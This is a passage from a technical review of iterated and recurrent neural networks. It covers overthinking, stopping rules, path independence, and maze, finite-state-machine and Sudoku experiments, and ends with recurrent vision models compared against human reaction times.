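The networks were trained only on 32-bit strings and 9×9 mazes, which are far smaller than the ones they were tested on. Input injection accounts for most of the improvement on strings and mazes. On strings, the progressive loss mainly cut the number of iterations needed by about half. With five layers per iteration, information takes roughly 100 iterations to cross 512 bits, so 237 is a little over twice the minimum. On mazes, the progressive loss made training more reliable, reducing the variation in accuracy between networks from about 15 percentage points to less than one. In chess, the best accuracies were nearly the same with either remedy or both, but only the networks with both kept their accuracy as iterations increased. The averages exclude networks that scored below 99% on their training data, which removed about half of the chess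 networks.

A further ablation fixed n at 0, so every recorded run began from the normal start. Accuracy on 512-bit strings fell from 97% to 90%, but the margins were about 2 and 6 points, so this is fairly weak evidence that the random starting point matters. In a preliminary experiment, Bansal and colleagues tried to encourage fast solutions by weighting errors more heavily at later iterations. Those networks solved 94% of 33×33 mazes but none of the 59×59 ones. Pressure to finish early, which Graves had built into adaptive computation time, may therefore hinder easy-to-hard generalisation.

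With both remedies, the networks also solved 74 of 100 mazes of 201×201, and 20 of the 26 failures had a single wrong pixel. One network solved an 801×801 maze in 20,000 iterations. (A caption in the paper gives 10,000, but the depth it states, 100,004 layers, fits 20,000.)

### Who chose the iteration?

The accuracies in the table are the highest reached at any iteration, so finding them required the answers to the test problems. In practice, nobody has those answers, and the best number of iterations for one problem size may be wrong for another. For networks with the progressive loss but no input injection, accuracy peaked at iteration 27 on 48-bit strings and at iteration 171 on 512-bit strings. A user who chose the number of iterations using the shorter strings would stop far too early on the longer ones, and no single number would work well for a mixture of lengths.

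Choosing the best iteration separately for each problem exaggerates accuracy even more. Suppose half of the mazes are solved only at iteration 7 and the other half only at iteration 12. Someone who knew the answers could choose the right iteration for each maze and report 100% accuracy, but using the same number of iterations for every maze would solve at most 50%.

The choice of when to stop makes little difference for networks with both remedies, because their accuracy stays flat after the peak. Bansal and colleagues point out that a user can set a large number of iterations in advance, which may be the most useful part of the result. Stopping at the right time matters much more for networks that overthink. In the main comparison, the researchers applied the confidence rule to the recurrent networks with neither remedy, to be fair to them. Their chess accuracy still fell sharply after about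 70 iterations, which suggests that these networks often gave higher confidence to later wrong answers than to earlier right ones.

### Path independence

Bansal and colleagues also ran networks on one 13×13 maze for 50 iterations, then replaced the state with one from a different maze. The networks with input injection recovered and solved the original maze 97% to 100% of the time. The networks without it never did, since the state was their only record of which maze they were solving.

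Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022) centred their explanation on this kind of recovery in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*. They call a network path independent if its long-run behaviour is the same from every starting state, whether that behaviour is a fixed point or a limit cycle. The earlier example h ← −h + 2 is not path independent, because starting at 0 gives 0, 2, 0, 2 and starting at 0.5 gives 0.5, 1.5, 0.5, 1.5. A path-independent network needs input injection to be useful. If the input affected only the starting state, the network would have the same long-run behaviour for every input.

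The asymptotic alignment score measures path independence. The network first runs on two problems, A and B, each from a starting state of zeros, until it reaches a final state. It then runs on A again from B's final state, and on B again from A's. The score is the average cosine similarity between each problem's old and new final states, where 1 means that the two vectors point in the same direction. A harsher test uses an optimiser to search for starting states that make the network give wrong answers. On 13×13 mazes, a network with a score of 1.00 still solved every maze under this attack, while the accuracy of a network with a score of 0.32 fell from 87% to 0%.

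(The 87% is itself a generous figure. Anil and colleagues stopped that network at iteration 12 because this gave the highest test accuracy of any count up to 60, while the path-independent network ran for up to 500 iterations.)

Across networks that differed in depth, learning rate and other training choices, those with high alignment scores were also the most accurate when they ran for far more iterations than in training. Networks with low scores got worse with long runs, even on problems of the training size. A correlation of this kind could have another cause, so the researchers retrained 12 prefix-sum networks with changes meant to raise or lower path independence:

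- To raise it, they began half of the training examples from random noise instead of zeros.
- In a separate attempt to raise it, they drew the number of training iterations at random.
- To lower it, they added a penalty for reaching similar final states from different starts.

The first two changes raised both the alignment scores and accuracy, and the penalty lowered both. Some networks trained with random starts and only six iterations did poorly when they stopped at six, but reached perfect accuracy on 32-bit strings when they ran for longer. This is better evidence than the correlation alone, but the changes also had other effects. For example, random starts train a network to recover from bad states, and a random number of iterations trains its answers at many depths, as PonderNet does. It is therefore hard to say how much of the gain came from path independence itself.

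The score can also be used on a single problem. Wrong answers tended to have low alignment, so a user could rerun a problem from a different starting state and distrust the answer if the final states disagree. This check takes extra computation but no labels. It would miss cases like the Sudoku failures that Shi and colleagues examined, where the state returned to the same wrong answer after every disturbance.

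### Right answers from states that never settle

Bansal and colleagues believed their networks converged to fixed points, because the state seemed to change less with each iteration. Anil and colleagues then found mazes on which a path-independent network entered a limit cycle but still gave the right answer. Consecutive states in these cycles differed by only about 0.5% to 1.5% of the state's size.

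Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, measured how common such cycles are in two released networks. DT-Net is Bansal and colleagues' best maze network. PI-Net is an equilibrium model from Anil and colleagues that solves for its final state with Broyden's method. For each maze size, they ran both networks on 100 mazes for 3,400 iterations. They then used topological data analysis to count the separate clusters and loops in the cloud of points formed by the last 400 states.

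On 9×9 mazes, DT-Net reached a fixed point in 15 cases out of 100 and alternated between two points in 79. On larger mazes, up to 59×59, it never reached a fixed point. It alternated between two points in 88 to 100 cases, depending on the size, and in a few others it switched back and forth between two loops. PI-Net always reached a fixed point, but DT-Net was more accurate. Given 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every test maze up to 99×99, while PI-Net's accuracy fell on mazes larger than 59×59.

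For DT-Net, a rule that waits for the state to stop changing would therefore almost never end the run, even long after the answer became correct. Watching the readout would work, and so would comparing each state with the one two iterations earlier. A fixed number of iterations also works, and Knutson and colleagues used one for their accuracy figures. For PI-Net, they found that the solver's limit on how much information it keeps from earlier steps also mattered. With the original code's limit of 40, the network failed on all 49×49 mazes, and they had to raise the limit to 1,000.

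### Forcing the state to converge

In *Rethinking Deep Thinking*, Bear, Prügel-Bennett and Hare (2024) took the opposite approach and made the update a contraction, which guarantees convergence. They had found that the recurrent layers in networks like those of Bansal and colleagues usually had spectral norms (the most a layer can stretch any vector) above 1, so the state can grow at every iteration. In long runs, it sometimes overflowed the computer's number range.

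Their design divides the weights of each recurrent layer by an estimate of its spectral norm, plus a small constant, to bring the norm just below 1. The usual shortcut connection, which adds a block's input h to its output B(h), could still stretch distances, so they replaced it with a weighted average:

(1 − γ) · h + γ · B(h)

Here γ is a learned value between 0 and 1. The input enters through a separate layer, which needs no limit because it adds the same amount at every iteration, whatever the state, and so doesn't affect the distance between two states.

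Bear and colleagues deliberately kept the contraction factor close to 1, because strong contraction would settle the state before information had crossed a large problem. But as in the earlier example with a = 0.99, the state can then be far from settling even when its latest step is tiny. A convergence test would need a very strict threshold, and they instead reported accuracy at fixed numbers of iterations.

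The new design was much more reliable. Of the 30 networks of each design trained on 32-bit strings and tested on 512 bits, 28 of the new design got above 90%, compared with two of the older one. These networks had 32 channels per layer, whereas Bansal and colleagues had used 400, so the comparison mostly concerns small networks. Tran, Phung and colleagues (2026) also note in *DART* that the progressive loss alone does not always prevent overthinking in small networks. Their method leaves the update unconstrained and trains the network towards slightly blurred versions of the correct answer, with a second network evaluating the results. They report steadier accuracy over iterations on mazes and chess.

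A network that is guaranteed to converge can still settle on a wrong answer. When Bear and colleagues trained their design on 9×9 mazes, it often learned trivial solutions that failed on larger ones, so they trained on 17×17 mazes and tested on 33×33. In chess, its performance peaked at about the same level as the older design's. They also trained it to find short round trips through 15 cities and tested it on 30. When distances were the same in both directions, its trips averaged 6.0 in length, compared with 15.0 for random trips and 3.5 for going to the nearest unvisited city each time.

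### Did the networks learn an algorithm?

The best case for saying yes comes from DT-Net's mistakes. One way to solve a maze by hand is dead-end filling, which means blocking off every dead end except the start and the goal, then blocking off the new dead ends this creates, until none are left. Only the solution remains, along with any loops in the maze, because a loop has no dead end. Each step depends only on a cell and its neighbours, so the method suits a convolutional network that repeats the same update.

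DT-Net was trained only on mazes without loops. When Knutson and colleagues gave it mazes with loops, it left the loops in its answers, as dead-end filling does. Its output matched that of dead-end filling on 98.8% of about 143,000 mazes of various sizes, with and without loops. The shared errors are better evidence that DT-Net works like dead-end filling than the shared correct answers, since any correct solver would give the same answer on mazes with a single solution.

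But the match did not hold when the mazes changed slightly. In training, the start had always been at a dead end, with one open neighbour. When the researchers allowed it more neighbours, DT-Net's accuracy on 9×9 mazes dropped from 100% to 72%, and PI-Net's from 100% to 94%. Dead-end filling would solve these mazes, so DT-Net seems to have learned something very close to a real algorithm that also depends on an accidental feature of its training data. The claim holds up reasonably well for larger mazes of the same kind, but poorly for mazes that differ in other ways. More iterations did not help here. On mazes with loops, DT-Net's output did not change after iteration 30.

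Knutson and colleagues tried to fix the problem with more varied training data. Adding even a few loops to the training mazes raised overall accuracy sharply. But the retrained networks were worse at extrapolating to larger mazes, and the researchers could no longer match the networks' answers to any known algorithm.

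## Looped transformers that simulate finite-state machines

Knutson and colleagues could only compare final answers to judge whether a maze network followed a known algorithm. With a finite-state machine, a short program can supply the correct result after every step, so researchers can check the intermediate work too. In *Learning to Compute Is Not Learning to Retain or Reuse*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used these checks to separate three failures that look the same on an accuracy curve. A network that gives a wrong answer after many iterations may never have computed the right one, or may have computed it and then lost it. The readout may also still give the right answer for one part of the problem while the rest of the computation can't use the state that holds it.

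### A task with a known answer at every step

A Mealy machine is always in one of a fixed set of states, and it reads one symbol, or action, at a time. The current state and the action together determine the next state and an output. Here is a small one that starts in state A:

| State | Action 0 | Action 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | go to B, output 1 | stay in A, output 0 |
| B | go to A, output 0 | go to C, output 0 |
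| C | stay in C, output 1 | go to A, output 1 |

Given the actions 0, 1, 1, the machine moves to B and outputs 1, moves to C and outputs 0, then moves back to A and outputs 1. If the first action had been 1, it would have stayed in A and output 0 all three times. An early mistake can therefore make every later answer wrong.

Zhou and colleagues gave a looped transformer a machine's starting state, its full transition table and up to 32 actions. For each action, the model had to predict the machine's new state and output. The machines had four, six or eight states and varied between examples, with shuffled names for the symbols, so the model had to look up each transition in its input. The model's repeated block had two transformer layers. Its hidden state started as zeros, and it received the input again at every iteration. In the main experiments, it ran one iteration per action.

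Each position could attend only to the table and to the actions up to its own, so the first five positions of a long input went through the same computation as a five-action input. Because training included every length up to 32, even a model graded only on its last position had to get position 5 right at iteration 5. In the measurements, the answer at each position did first become correct at the iteration with the same number. Correct answers therefore advance by one position per iteration, and the researchers call their leading edge the frontier.

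### Which answers survive extra iterations

The simplest training objective scored only the answer at the last position after the last iteration, so it did not require the answer at position 5 to be right at iteration 6 or later. A second objective scored every position after the last iteration, so for a 32-action input, the answer at position 5 still had to be right at iteration 32. A third scored one randomly chosen position per example, which imposed the same requirement on average while scoring far fewer answers.

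Two more objectives varied the number of iterations. Both applied the loss at the last position twice, once after a run with eight more iterations than there were actions and once after a run that stopped at a random point between the number of actions and that maximum. In the random-exit version, gradients flowed back through both runs in full. In the other, which Zhou and colleagues adapted from Bansal and colleagues' progressive loss, the second run's gradients flowed back only to a random earlier iteration.

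The table shows accuracy on 32-action inputs, averaged over three networks per objective. The first four numeric columns cover only the last position.

| What training graded | Iteration 32 | Iteration 40 | Iteration 64 | Iteration 96 | All positions right at 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last position | 100% | 28.4% | 22.3% | 22.1% | 0% |
| Every position | 100% | 100% | 94.3% | 82.2% | 74.3% |
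| One random position | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 96.6% | 96.0% |
| Last position, random exit | 100% | 100% | 97.9% | 86.3% | 29.6% |
| Last position, progressive loss | 69.3% | 70.3% | 58.5% | 38.1% | 0% |

For the networks in the first row, running one iteration too many lowered accuracy from 100% to 60.8%. Testing them only at iteration 32 would not have revealed this drop.

Grading one random position seems to work better than grading all of them, but with only three networks each, this is weak evidence. Two of the networks trained on every position still had 100% accuracy at iteration 96, while the third had fallen to 46%. It is clearer that retention doesn't require a graded answer at every position of every example, though it still requires knowing the correct intermediate answers, which real tasks often lack.

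Varying the stopping point avoids that requirement. In a separate comparison with six pairs of networks, Zhou and colleagues graded only the last position. They trained half of the networks with exactly four extra iterations and the other half with a random number from zero to eight, which also averages four. At iteration 64, the fixed group was right 30.0% of the time and the random group 85.6%. At iteration 36, the fixed group did better, 94.0% to 87.3%, partly because some networks in the random group never fully learned the task.

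The progressive loss did badly, mostly because it hindered learning. Two of the three networks trained with it never got above 60%. The third reached 100% at iteration 40 but had dropped to 27% by iteration 96. The random-exit networks were trained with the same examples and stopping points. They differed only in how far back the gradients went, though this also gave them about a quarter more training computation. This suggests that the random stopping point may have helped more than the interrupted gradients in the maze experiments of Bansal and colleagues. It doesn't overturn their results, which came from convolutional networks.

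Better retention did not reliably carry over to longer inputs. With 64 actions as input, the networks trained on the last position were right 97.8% of the time at iteration 64, compared with 85.9% for those trained on one random position. By iteration 192, the ranking had reversed, with accuracy down to 17.1% for the networks trained on the last position and 60.6% for those trained on a random one.

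### Swapping a state between two inputs

The networks trained on the last position almost never had all 32 answers right at once, even at iteration 32. They might have skipped the intermediate states, or computed each one correctly and then lost it. To find out which, Zhou and colleagues copied part of one run into another.

In the small machine above, suppose one run has the actions 0, 1, 1 and another has 1, 1, 1. After the first action, the first run should be in B and the second in A. We then copy the second run's hidden vector for position 1 into the first run and change nothing else. If the network uses that vector to compute the later states, the first run should continue from A, stay there and output 0 twice. If the network doesn't use it, the run will go on to C and then A as before.

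The experiment used the vector of 128 numbers at position 8, just after iteration 8. Of 256 pairs of inputs, 237 had different correct continuations. For all 237, each of the ten networks followed the other input's continuation, with every state and output correct from position 9 to position 32. The researchers read each position at its own iteration, when its answer had just appeared. So the networks computed the intermediate states in order, and scored low at iteration 32 because they had lost them by then.

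The timing of a swap matters, even in networks with good retention. In networks trained on every position, Zhou and colleagues took a vector from position 16 at iteration 20, four iterations after its answer had appeared, and inserted it into another run at iteration 20. The vector still gave the right answer at the readout, but the next position never followed it. A fresh vector from iteration 16, inserted at iteration 20, also had no effect on its own, but it worked 94.6% of the time when the researchers also reset the next position to its earlier value. With the same reset, the older vector worked 26.3% of the time, almost exactly the rate for the reset alone. Two vectors that give the same correct answer can therefore have very different effects on the next position.

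A related test used 771 inputs that six of the smaller networks answered correctly at iteration 32 but wrongly at iteration 33. Before running iteration 33, the researchers reset the last two positions to their states from one iteration earlier, and all 771 answers were correct. This shows that the first damage is at the end of the sequence, but it isn't a repair, because it mostly repeats the computation of iteration 32.

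### Freezing a state when its answer appears

Some halting rules, such as the Universal Transformer's, freeze each position's state separately. Zhou and colleagues tested the earliest point at which such a rule might reasonably freeze a state. They saved each position's vector at the iteration when its answer first appeared, and restored it after every later iteration. As a control, they stored the answer outside the network and let the state keep changing.

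Storing the answers kept essentially all of them correct. Freezing the states lowered accuracy on the last position to 4.1% in the networks trained on one random position, and to 6.3% in those with random exits. Both groups had kept at least 97% of their answers for 32 extra iterations, so good retention did not prevent the drop.

The errors begin at position 3. At iteration 3, this position takes in information from position 1, which the procedure froze after iteration 1. Position 1 still gives its own answer correctly but has missed the update at iteration 2. In the networks trained on the last position, that one missing update lowers accuracy at position 3 to 68%, and the errors build up at later positions. Freezing only the first eight positions harmed the final answer nearly as much, although the other 24 could still update.

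Freezing each state two iterations after its answer appeared restored accuracy to 99.8% in the networks trained on one random position. The networks with random exits reached 87.2% with that delay and needed a delay of four iterations to reach 99.8%. A delay of one iteration was unreliable, giving accuracies of 100%, 83% and 58% in the three networks trained on one random position.

It is unclear what those last updates add. The networks had no explicit information about position or iteration number, so later positions may use the changing state to identify the action just before theirs. Freezing the state would then remove that signal. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish this explanation from the possibility that the state is unfinished.

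They also tried the maze network that Bansal and colleagues had released. On 32 mazes of 9×9, it gave the right solution at every iteration from 25 to 120. When the researchers froze each pixel after the last iteration at which its answer changed, the network solved none of the mazes. It solved 3 when they froze each pixel one iteration later, 28 when they waited two iterations and all 32 when they waited four. The pattern is the same in a different architecture on a different task, but this is one network on a few small mazes, and its readout combines neighbouring pixels, so a frozen pixel's answer can still change slightly.

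Per-position halting should therefore either let a position run for a few iterations after its answer settles, or fix its answer and let its state keep updating. The Universal Transformer's published code does something close to the second. But updating the state uses the computation that halting is usually meant to save. Also, none of these networks were trained with freezing, and one that was might learn to prepare its states sooner or to halt later.

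The evidence comes mainly from one artificial task and one small architecture, with three to ten networks per condition. Zhou and colleagues do not claim to have explained why answers fade or to have found a general remedy.

### Training sets the speed of the computation

In these experiments, the frontier moved one position per iteration because the researchers had allowed one iteration per action. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Recurrence Become an Algorithm?*, varied the number of iterations allowed per action. In their main task, each symbol stands for a permutation, such as one of the 24 ways to rearrange four objects. The network must report the combined effect of all the permutations so far, which serves as the machine's state. The earlier prefix-sum task is the simplest problem of this kind, with only two elements.

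The stopping rule in training was a number of iterations set by the input's length n, and the networks' speed followed it closely:

| Iterations in training | Positions solved per iteration |
|---|---|
| 2n | 0.51 |
| n | 1.00 |
| n/2 | 2.00 |
| n/4 | 4.00 |

The networks worked through the sequence just fast enough to finish within the available iterations. In theory, a looped transformer could do this task in a number of iterations proportional to the logarithm of n, by combining pairs, then pairs of pairs and so on. Zhang and colleagues' networks instead worked along the sequence in order. The researchers call the match between speed and available iterations an empirical regularity, because they did not search for faster solutions that training could have found just as easily.

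Some of Zhou and colleagues' networks fit the same pattern. In those trained with two iterations per action, the answer at position k appeared at iteration 2k − 1. On sequences of 32 actions, these networks were right 100% of the time at iteration 64 but 2.9% of the time at iteration 32, which was the ideal stopping point for another network with the same architecture.

Zhang and colleagues also trained networks on a tight schedule, with about 8 iterations for 32 symbols. In the task with four objects, these networks got 69% of positions right at 8 iterations. Accuracy rose to 97% at 16 iterations, because the frontier had time to reach the end, but fell to 78% at 48. Accuracy fell further in addition modulo 60 (where totals wrap around at 60), from 75% at 8 iterations to 5% at 48. Networks with a looser schedule were more stable. In a harder task with the 120 permutations of five objects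 and one iteration per symbol, accuracy rose steadily to 99% at iteration 32.

Zhang and colleagues also question some common ways of examining iterated networks. Once the state has converged, skipping an iteration changes nothing, whatever method produced the answer. In 50 networks they tested, skipping an iteration never spoiled a solved example, yet accuracy on longer inputs ranged from 0% to 100% across the group those networks came from. They report that path independence also failed to predict which random starts would generalise, unlike in the work of Anil and colleagues. A better predictor was how the number of iterations before the answer settled grew with input length.

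### Random and learned stopping times in training

Ying Fan and colleagues reported in 2025 that looped transformers can handle longer inputs than they were trained on, in tasks such as parity and binary addition. During training, they set the number of loop iterations equal to the input length. In *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping*, Kuo, Chayti and colleagues (2026) used the same architecture to check how dependable the results are. They trained on lengths below 20, tested on lengths from 20 to 60, and repeated each experiment with 32 random starts for addition and 18 for the other tasks. Networks that performed equally well on short inputs could perform very differently on long ones.

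Kuo and colleagues blame the fixed link between length and iteration count. A network that always stops after n iterations can learn a computation that gives the right answer after exactly n iterations but not after slightly more or fewer. They compared Fan and colleagues' rule with three others: always 20 iterations, a random number within five of n, and a learned distribution.

The learned method, RL-Halting, has a small output that assigns a probability to each possible stopping point. During training, it samples one stopping point per example, measures the answer's error there, and makes that stopping point more likely if the error was lower than usual. PonderNet instead measures the error at every iteration. After training, RL-Halting uses the answer at the most probable stopping point, up to a limit of 30 iterations.

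The next table gives the percentage of long inputs for which the whole output was right. The figure in brackets is the percentage when the correct answers are used to choose the best iteration for each input. In the first two rows, the figure outside the brackets is calculated from the gap Kuo and colleagues report between the two figures.

| Iterations in training | Addition | Bracket sequences | Listing unique symbols | Copying |
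|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 | 17.8 (34.2) | 51.8 (84.6) | 24.4 (66.1) | 33.0 (62.3) |
| Input length n | 14.3 (22.1) | 34.2 (66.6) | 64.5 (78.5) | 43.8 (68.7) |
| Random, within 5 of n | 29.6 (30.9) | 85.4 (88.2) | 68.8 (73.2) | 54.4 (55.9) |
| Learned | 39.2 (45.0) | 93.2 (97.5) | 77.5 (82.8) | 41.3 (43.2) |

Choosing the best iteration afterwards can change the ranking. On copying, Fan and colleagues' rule appears to be the best of the four at 68.7% when scored this way, but it solves only 43.8% when scored at the iteration where it stops. With random stopping, the two scores are nearly equal on every task, because the answer stays the same over more iterations.

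Learned stopping gave the best usable accuracy on three tasks and also varied least between random starts. On addition, the standard deviation was 2.7 points, compared with 9.9 for Fan and colleagues' rule. But learned stopping did poorly on copying, where its networks gave similar results and were mostly wrong. Stability seems useful mainly when the network has learned something that works on longer inputs. On addition, randomly varying the count by up to ten gave lower accuracy than varying it by up to five.

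Randomness may not be essential. Kuo and colleagues also got steadier results when they averaged the errors at several nearby iterations. This fits with Zhou and colleagues' findings, since both methods require the answer to be right at more than one iteration.

### Chains of facts stored in the weights

Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues (2026), in *Loop, Think, & Generalize*, object that Fan and colleagues' rule requires knowing in advance how much computation each example needs. Input length indicates this for addition, but for other tasks it often doesn't. They trained networks to follow chains of facts, such as "the spouse of the performer of Imagine", which takes two steps (hops). Their artificial world had 200 entities and 10 relations. Each relation led from every entity to exactly one other, so this world was also a finite-state machine, with entities as states and relations as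 actions. Unlike in Zhou and colleagues' task, the network had to memorise the transition table in its weights.

Training introduced longer chains only after the network had reached 95% on the current ones. Some networks ran a four-layer block a fixed number of times, from one to eight. Others ran it a random number of times, between two and eight, drawn for each batch. A network with eight iterations learned chains of up to 16 hops, and could solve chains of up to 24 when given more iterations after training. The networks with random iteration counts learned even longer chains. When Kohli and colleagues trained all the networks on the same chains, of up to 12 hops, those with random counts and those with a fixed count of eight both solved chains of up to 19. Random counts had therefore helped networks learn longer chains during training, but did not help them generalize further beyond those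 chains.

Overthinking also occurred in these networks. The correct answer's margin over the highest-scoring wrong answer rose to a peak and then fell, though more slowly in networks trained with random iteration counts. The peak was lower for longer chains, so a smaller decline could make the answer wrong. Input injection did not solve the problem, as it had in the maze networks.

Kohli and colleagues first tried the convergence rule from the Huginn experiments. It often stopped too early, when the output distribution was barely changing but still spread over many possible answers. So they also required the entropy (a measure of this spread) to be below 3.00. This threshold is loose, since 20 equally likely answers have an entropy of about 3 with natural logarithms. Even so, with the combined rule the model used more iterations on longer chains and was more accurate overall.

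In an earlier version of the experiment, networks trained on chains of up to 40 hops seemed to solve chains of 80, but they were using a shortcut. Several entities could lead to the same one, so the end of a chain often gave away the answer. The researchers discovered this when they replaced parts of the internal state and found that only the last few relations mattered. With a weaker check, they would have mistaken the shortcut for successful reasoning over many more iterations. Requiring each relation to lead to a different entity from every starting point removed the shortcut.

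### InfiLoop and very long runs

Most of these remedies change the training objective. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, change how one iteration passes its result to the next. Their design, InfiLoop, builds on the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), a small puzzle solver in which each new state completely replaces the last. In InfiLoop, the block's output z(t) is only a proposal, and the state moves part of the way towards it:

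h(t) = h(t−1) + γ(t) · (z(t) − h(t−1))

The step size γ(t) lies between 0 and 1. To compute it, a small learned scorer gives the proposal a positive weight e(t), and the network compares this with D(t−1), the total weight of earlier proposals:

γ(t) = e(t) / (β · D(t−1) + e(t))

D(t) = β · D(t−1) + e(t)

The learned number β, about 0.44 in the trained network, makes older proposals count for less. If every proposal has a weight of 1, D settles at about 1.79 and γ at 0.56. A proposal with a weight of 10 would then move the state 93% of the way toward it, and one with a weight of 0.1 only 11%. The network needs to store only the running totals, so its memory use doesn't grow with the number of iterations.

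Li and colleagues tested InfiLoop on very hard Sudoku puzzles against a TRM with the same training schedule. The TRM's accuracy peaked at 62.2% after running 468 transformer layers and fell to 58.1% after 1,872, by which point InfiLoop had reached 90.9%. Among puzzles that both had solved, the TRM lost 19.7% of the solutions within 36 more rounds of updates, and InfiLoop lost none. InfiLoop also kept all its solutions after the researchers disturbed its state by up to 30%.

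The step size averaged about 0.40 while the network was still searching, rose to 0.91 when the solution appeared, and then fell to 0.56. The scorer had evidently learned to recognise correct boards, although it was given no labels for them in training. But the scorer accounts for only part of the gain. When all proposals were weighted equally, which gives a plain running average, accuracy after 1,872 layers was still 84.1%.

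The longest runs had 24,960 layers, or 12,480 applications of the two-layer block, so the claim of "tens of thousands of iterations" fits the number of layers better than the number of iterations. The block was still applied about 50 times as often as in training. Accuracy barely changed, rising from 92.4% at 3,744 layers to 92.7% at 24,960. The paper's headline figure of 97.9% is higher than any point on this curve, and Li and colleagues do not explain the difference.

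Replacing the whole state each time doesn't always make accuracy decline, either. Li and colleagues trained a second TRM with its original recipe, and this model solved 73.6% of the puzzles in the standard test and 83.7% after 24,960 layers. InfiLoop's clearest advantage is that the stopping rule matters less. All these runs had a fixed length, and a user who sets InfiLoop's length far too high wastes computation but keeps the solutions.

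## Recurrent vision networks compared with human reaction times

People take longer to recognise some pictures than others. A recurrent image classifier with a suitable stopping rule also needs more iterations for some pictures, so researchers can compare its iteration counts with human reaction times picture by picture. In a long-standing theory of human decisions, people decide when the evidence they have accumulated reaches a threshold. In *Recurrent neural networks can explain flexible trading of speed and accuracy*, Spoerer, Kietzmann and colleagues (2020) turned this idea into a stopping rule for networks.

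### Stopping at an entropy threshold

After each iteration, the readout assigns a probability to every category. The entropy of these probabilities is

H = −(p₁ ln p₁ + p₂ ln p₂ + ...)

Entropy is 0 when one category has all the probability and highest when all categories are equally likely. With two categories, probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.69, and 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.33. The network iterates until the entropy falls below a set value, and the number of iterations counts as its reaction time. Spoerer and colleagues applied the threshold to the average of all readouts so far. If the entropy never fell below the threshold, they used the answer from the eighth and last iteration.

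The network had seven convolutional layers, each of which also received its own output from the previous iteration. During training, its answer was scored after every iteration. It had separate normalisation settings for each of its eight iterations, so its update differed slightly each time, and it had no settings for running longer.

On ImageNet, a large set of photographs in 1,000 categories, the recurrent network was right 64.4% of the time. A feedforward network (one without recurrence) with twice as many layers and the same number of weights reached 62.7%. But the recurrent network also used more computation when it ran for all eight iterations, so Spoerer and colleagues varied the entropy threshold and plotted accuracy against average computation. The recurrent network's curve passed almost exactly through the points for the feedforward networks. When average computation was matched,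 the accuracies differed by less than 0.4 percentage points in all but one comparison, where the gap was 0.7.

Stopping early on easy images made this possible. When it ran the same number of iterations on every image, the recurrent network was somewhat less accurate than a feedforward network that used a similar amount of computation. So the entropy rule saved a useful amount of computation, unlike adaptive computation time in the experiments of Fojo and colleagues.

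The networks also showed some overthinking. When the researchers used only the latest readout instead of the average, accuracy fell at later iterations and at the strictest thresholds. They suggest that training for a correct answer at every iteration favoured early answers at the expense of later ones.

### The sequential probability ratio test

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald worked out how to decide between two hypotheses, A and B, when observations arrive one at a time. His sequential probability ratio test keeps a running ratio. Each new observation multiplies it by

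probability of the observation if A is true / probability of the observation if B is true

The test stops and accepts A when the ratio reaches an upper limit, or B when it reaches a lower one. Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with equal or lower error rates needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The proof assumes that the observations are independent under each hypothesis.

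Suppose a picture shows either an animal (A) or an object (B), with equal probability. Each brief glimpse gives the impression "animal" 75% of the time if it is an animal and 25% of the time if it is an object. Every "animal" impression therefore multiplies the ratio by 3. To be 95% sure, we need a ratio of at least 19. Three "animal" impressions in a row give:

| Glimpse | Ratio | Probability of an animal | Entropy |
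|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 2 | 9 | 90% | 0.33 |
| 3 | 27 | 96.4% | 0.15 |

The test stops after the third glimpse. A probability of 95% corresponds to an entropy of about 0.20, so in this example an entropy threshold of 0.20 would stop the test at the same point.

If we counted a single glimpse three times, the calculation would still give 96.4%, but the real probability would be 75%, so we would be wrong one time in four instead of one in 28.

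An iterated network is closer to this second situation. The photograph stays the same, and the network computes each state from the one before, so its readouts are not independent evidence. Spoerer and colleagues acknowledge this, although averaging the readouts still helped. Further iterations can extract more information from the same photograph, but Wald's guarantee about error rates does not apply.

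This may also be a real difference between networks and people. In *Emergent mechanisms of evidence integration in recurrent neural networks* (2018), networks trained on images with unchanging noise gained nothing from processing them for longer, whereas people take longer over such images. The reason may be that people have internal noise, which extra time can average out, while those networks had none.

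### Predicting how long people take

For the human comparison, Spoerer and colleagues asked 20 people to decide as quickly as possible whether each of 96 pictures showed something animate. The task was easy. For 91 of the pictures, the median participant made no mistakes. They then trained new readouts for this question at eight points in each network. In the feedforward networks, these points were at different depths, so those networks could also have reaction times.

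They chose each network's entropy threshold to maximise the correlation between the network's times and the human times, then tested the predictions on people and pictures left out of the fitting. The recurrent network trained on ecoset, a collection of photographs meant to be closer to what people see in daily life, predicted human times better than any feedforward network. No network predicted a person's times as well as the average of the other participants' times did.

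The most informative control was a feedforward network that performed the same sequence of computations as the recurrent one but used separate weights for each iteration, giving it over seven times as many weights. It classified images more accurately but predicted human reaction times less well, so depth of computation alone doesn't explain the recurrent network's advantage. Spoerer and colleagues conclude that reusing the same connections may be important. However, some of the advantage may come from the recurrent network's new readout, which could carry its previous output forward, while each readout in the feedforward networks was separate. Training images also mattered, since one of the feedforward designs predicted human reaction times better after training on ecoset than on ImageNet.

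### Making vision networks stable

An eight-iteration network can produce only eight different reaction times. Finer measurements need more iterations, and the network's state has to remain useful throughout. In *Stable and expressive recurrent vision models*, Linsley, Ashok and colleagues (2020) found that it often doesn't. They trained a recurrent network on Pathfinder, a task in which it had to mark the dashed curve that starts at a white dot and ignore the other curves. With conventional training, their graphics card had enough memory for only six iterations. At iteration 6, the overlap between the network's answer and the true curve was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. By iteration 40, the network no longer marked the curve correctly.

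Recurrent back-propagation avoids the memory problem by calculating gradients from the final state alone, as deep equilibrium models do. But it assumes that the state has settled, and the same network reached an overlap of at most 0.71 when trained this way. Linsley and colleagues could force the state to settle by using functions that squash large values, but this made training unreliable.

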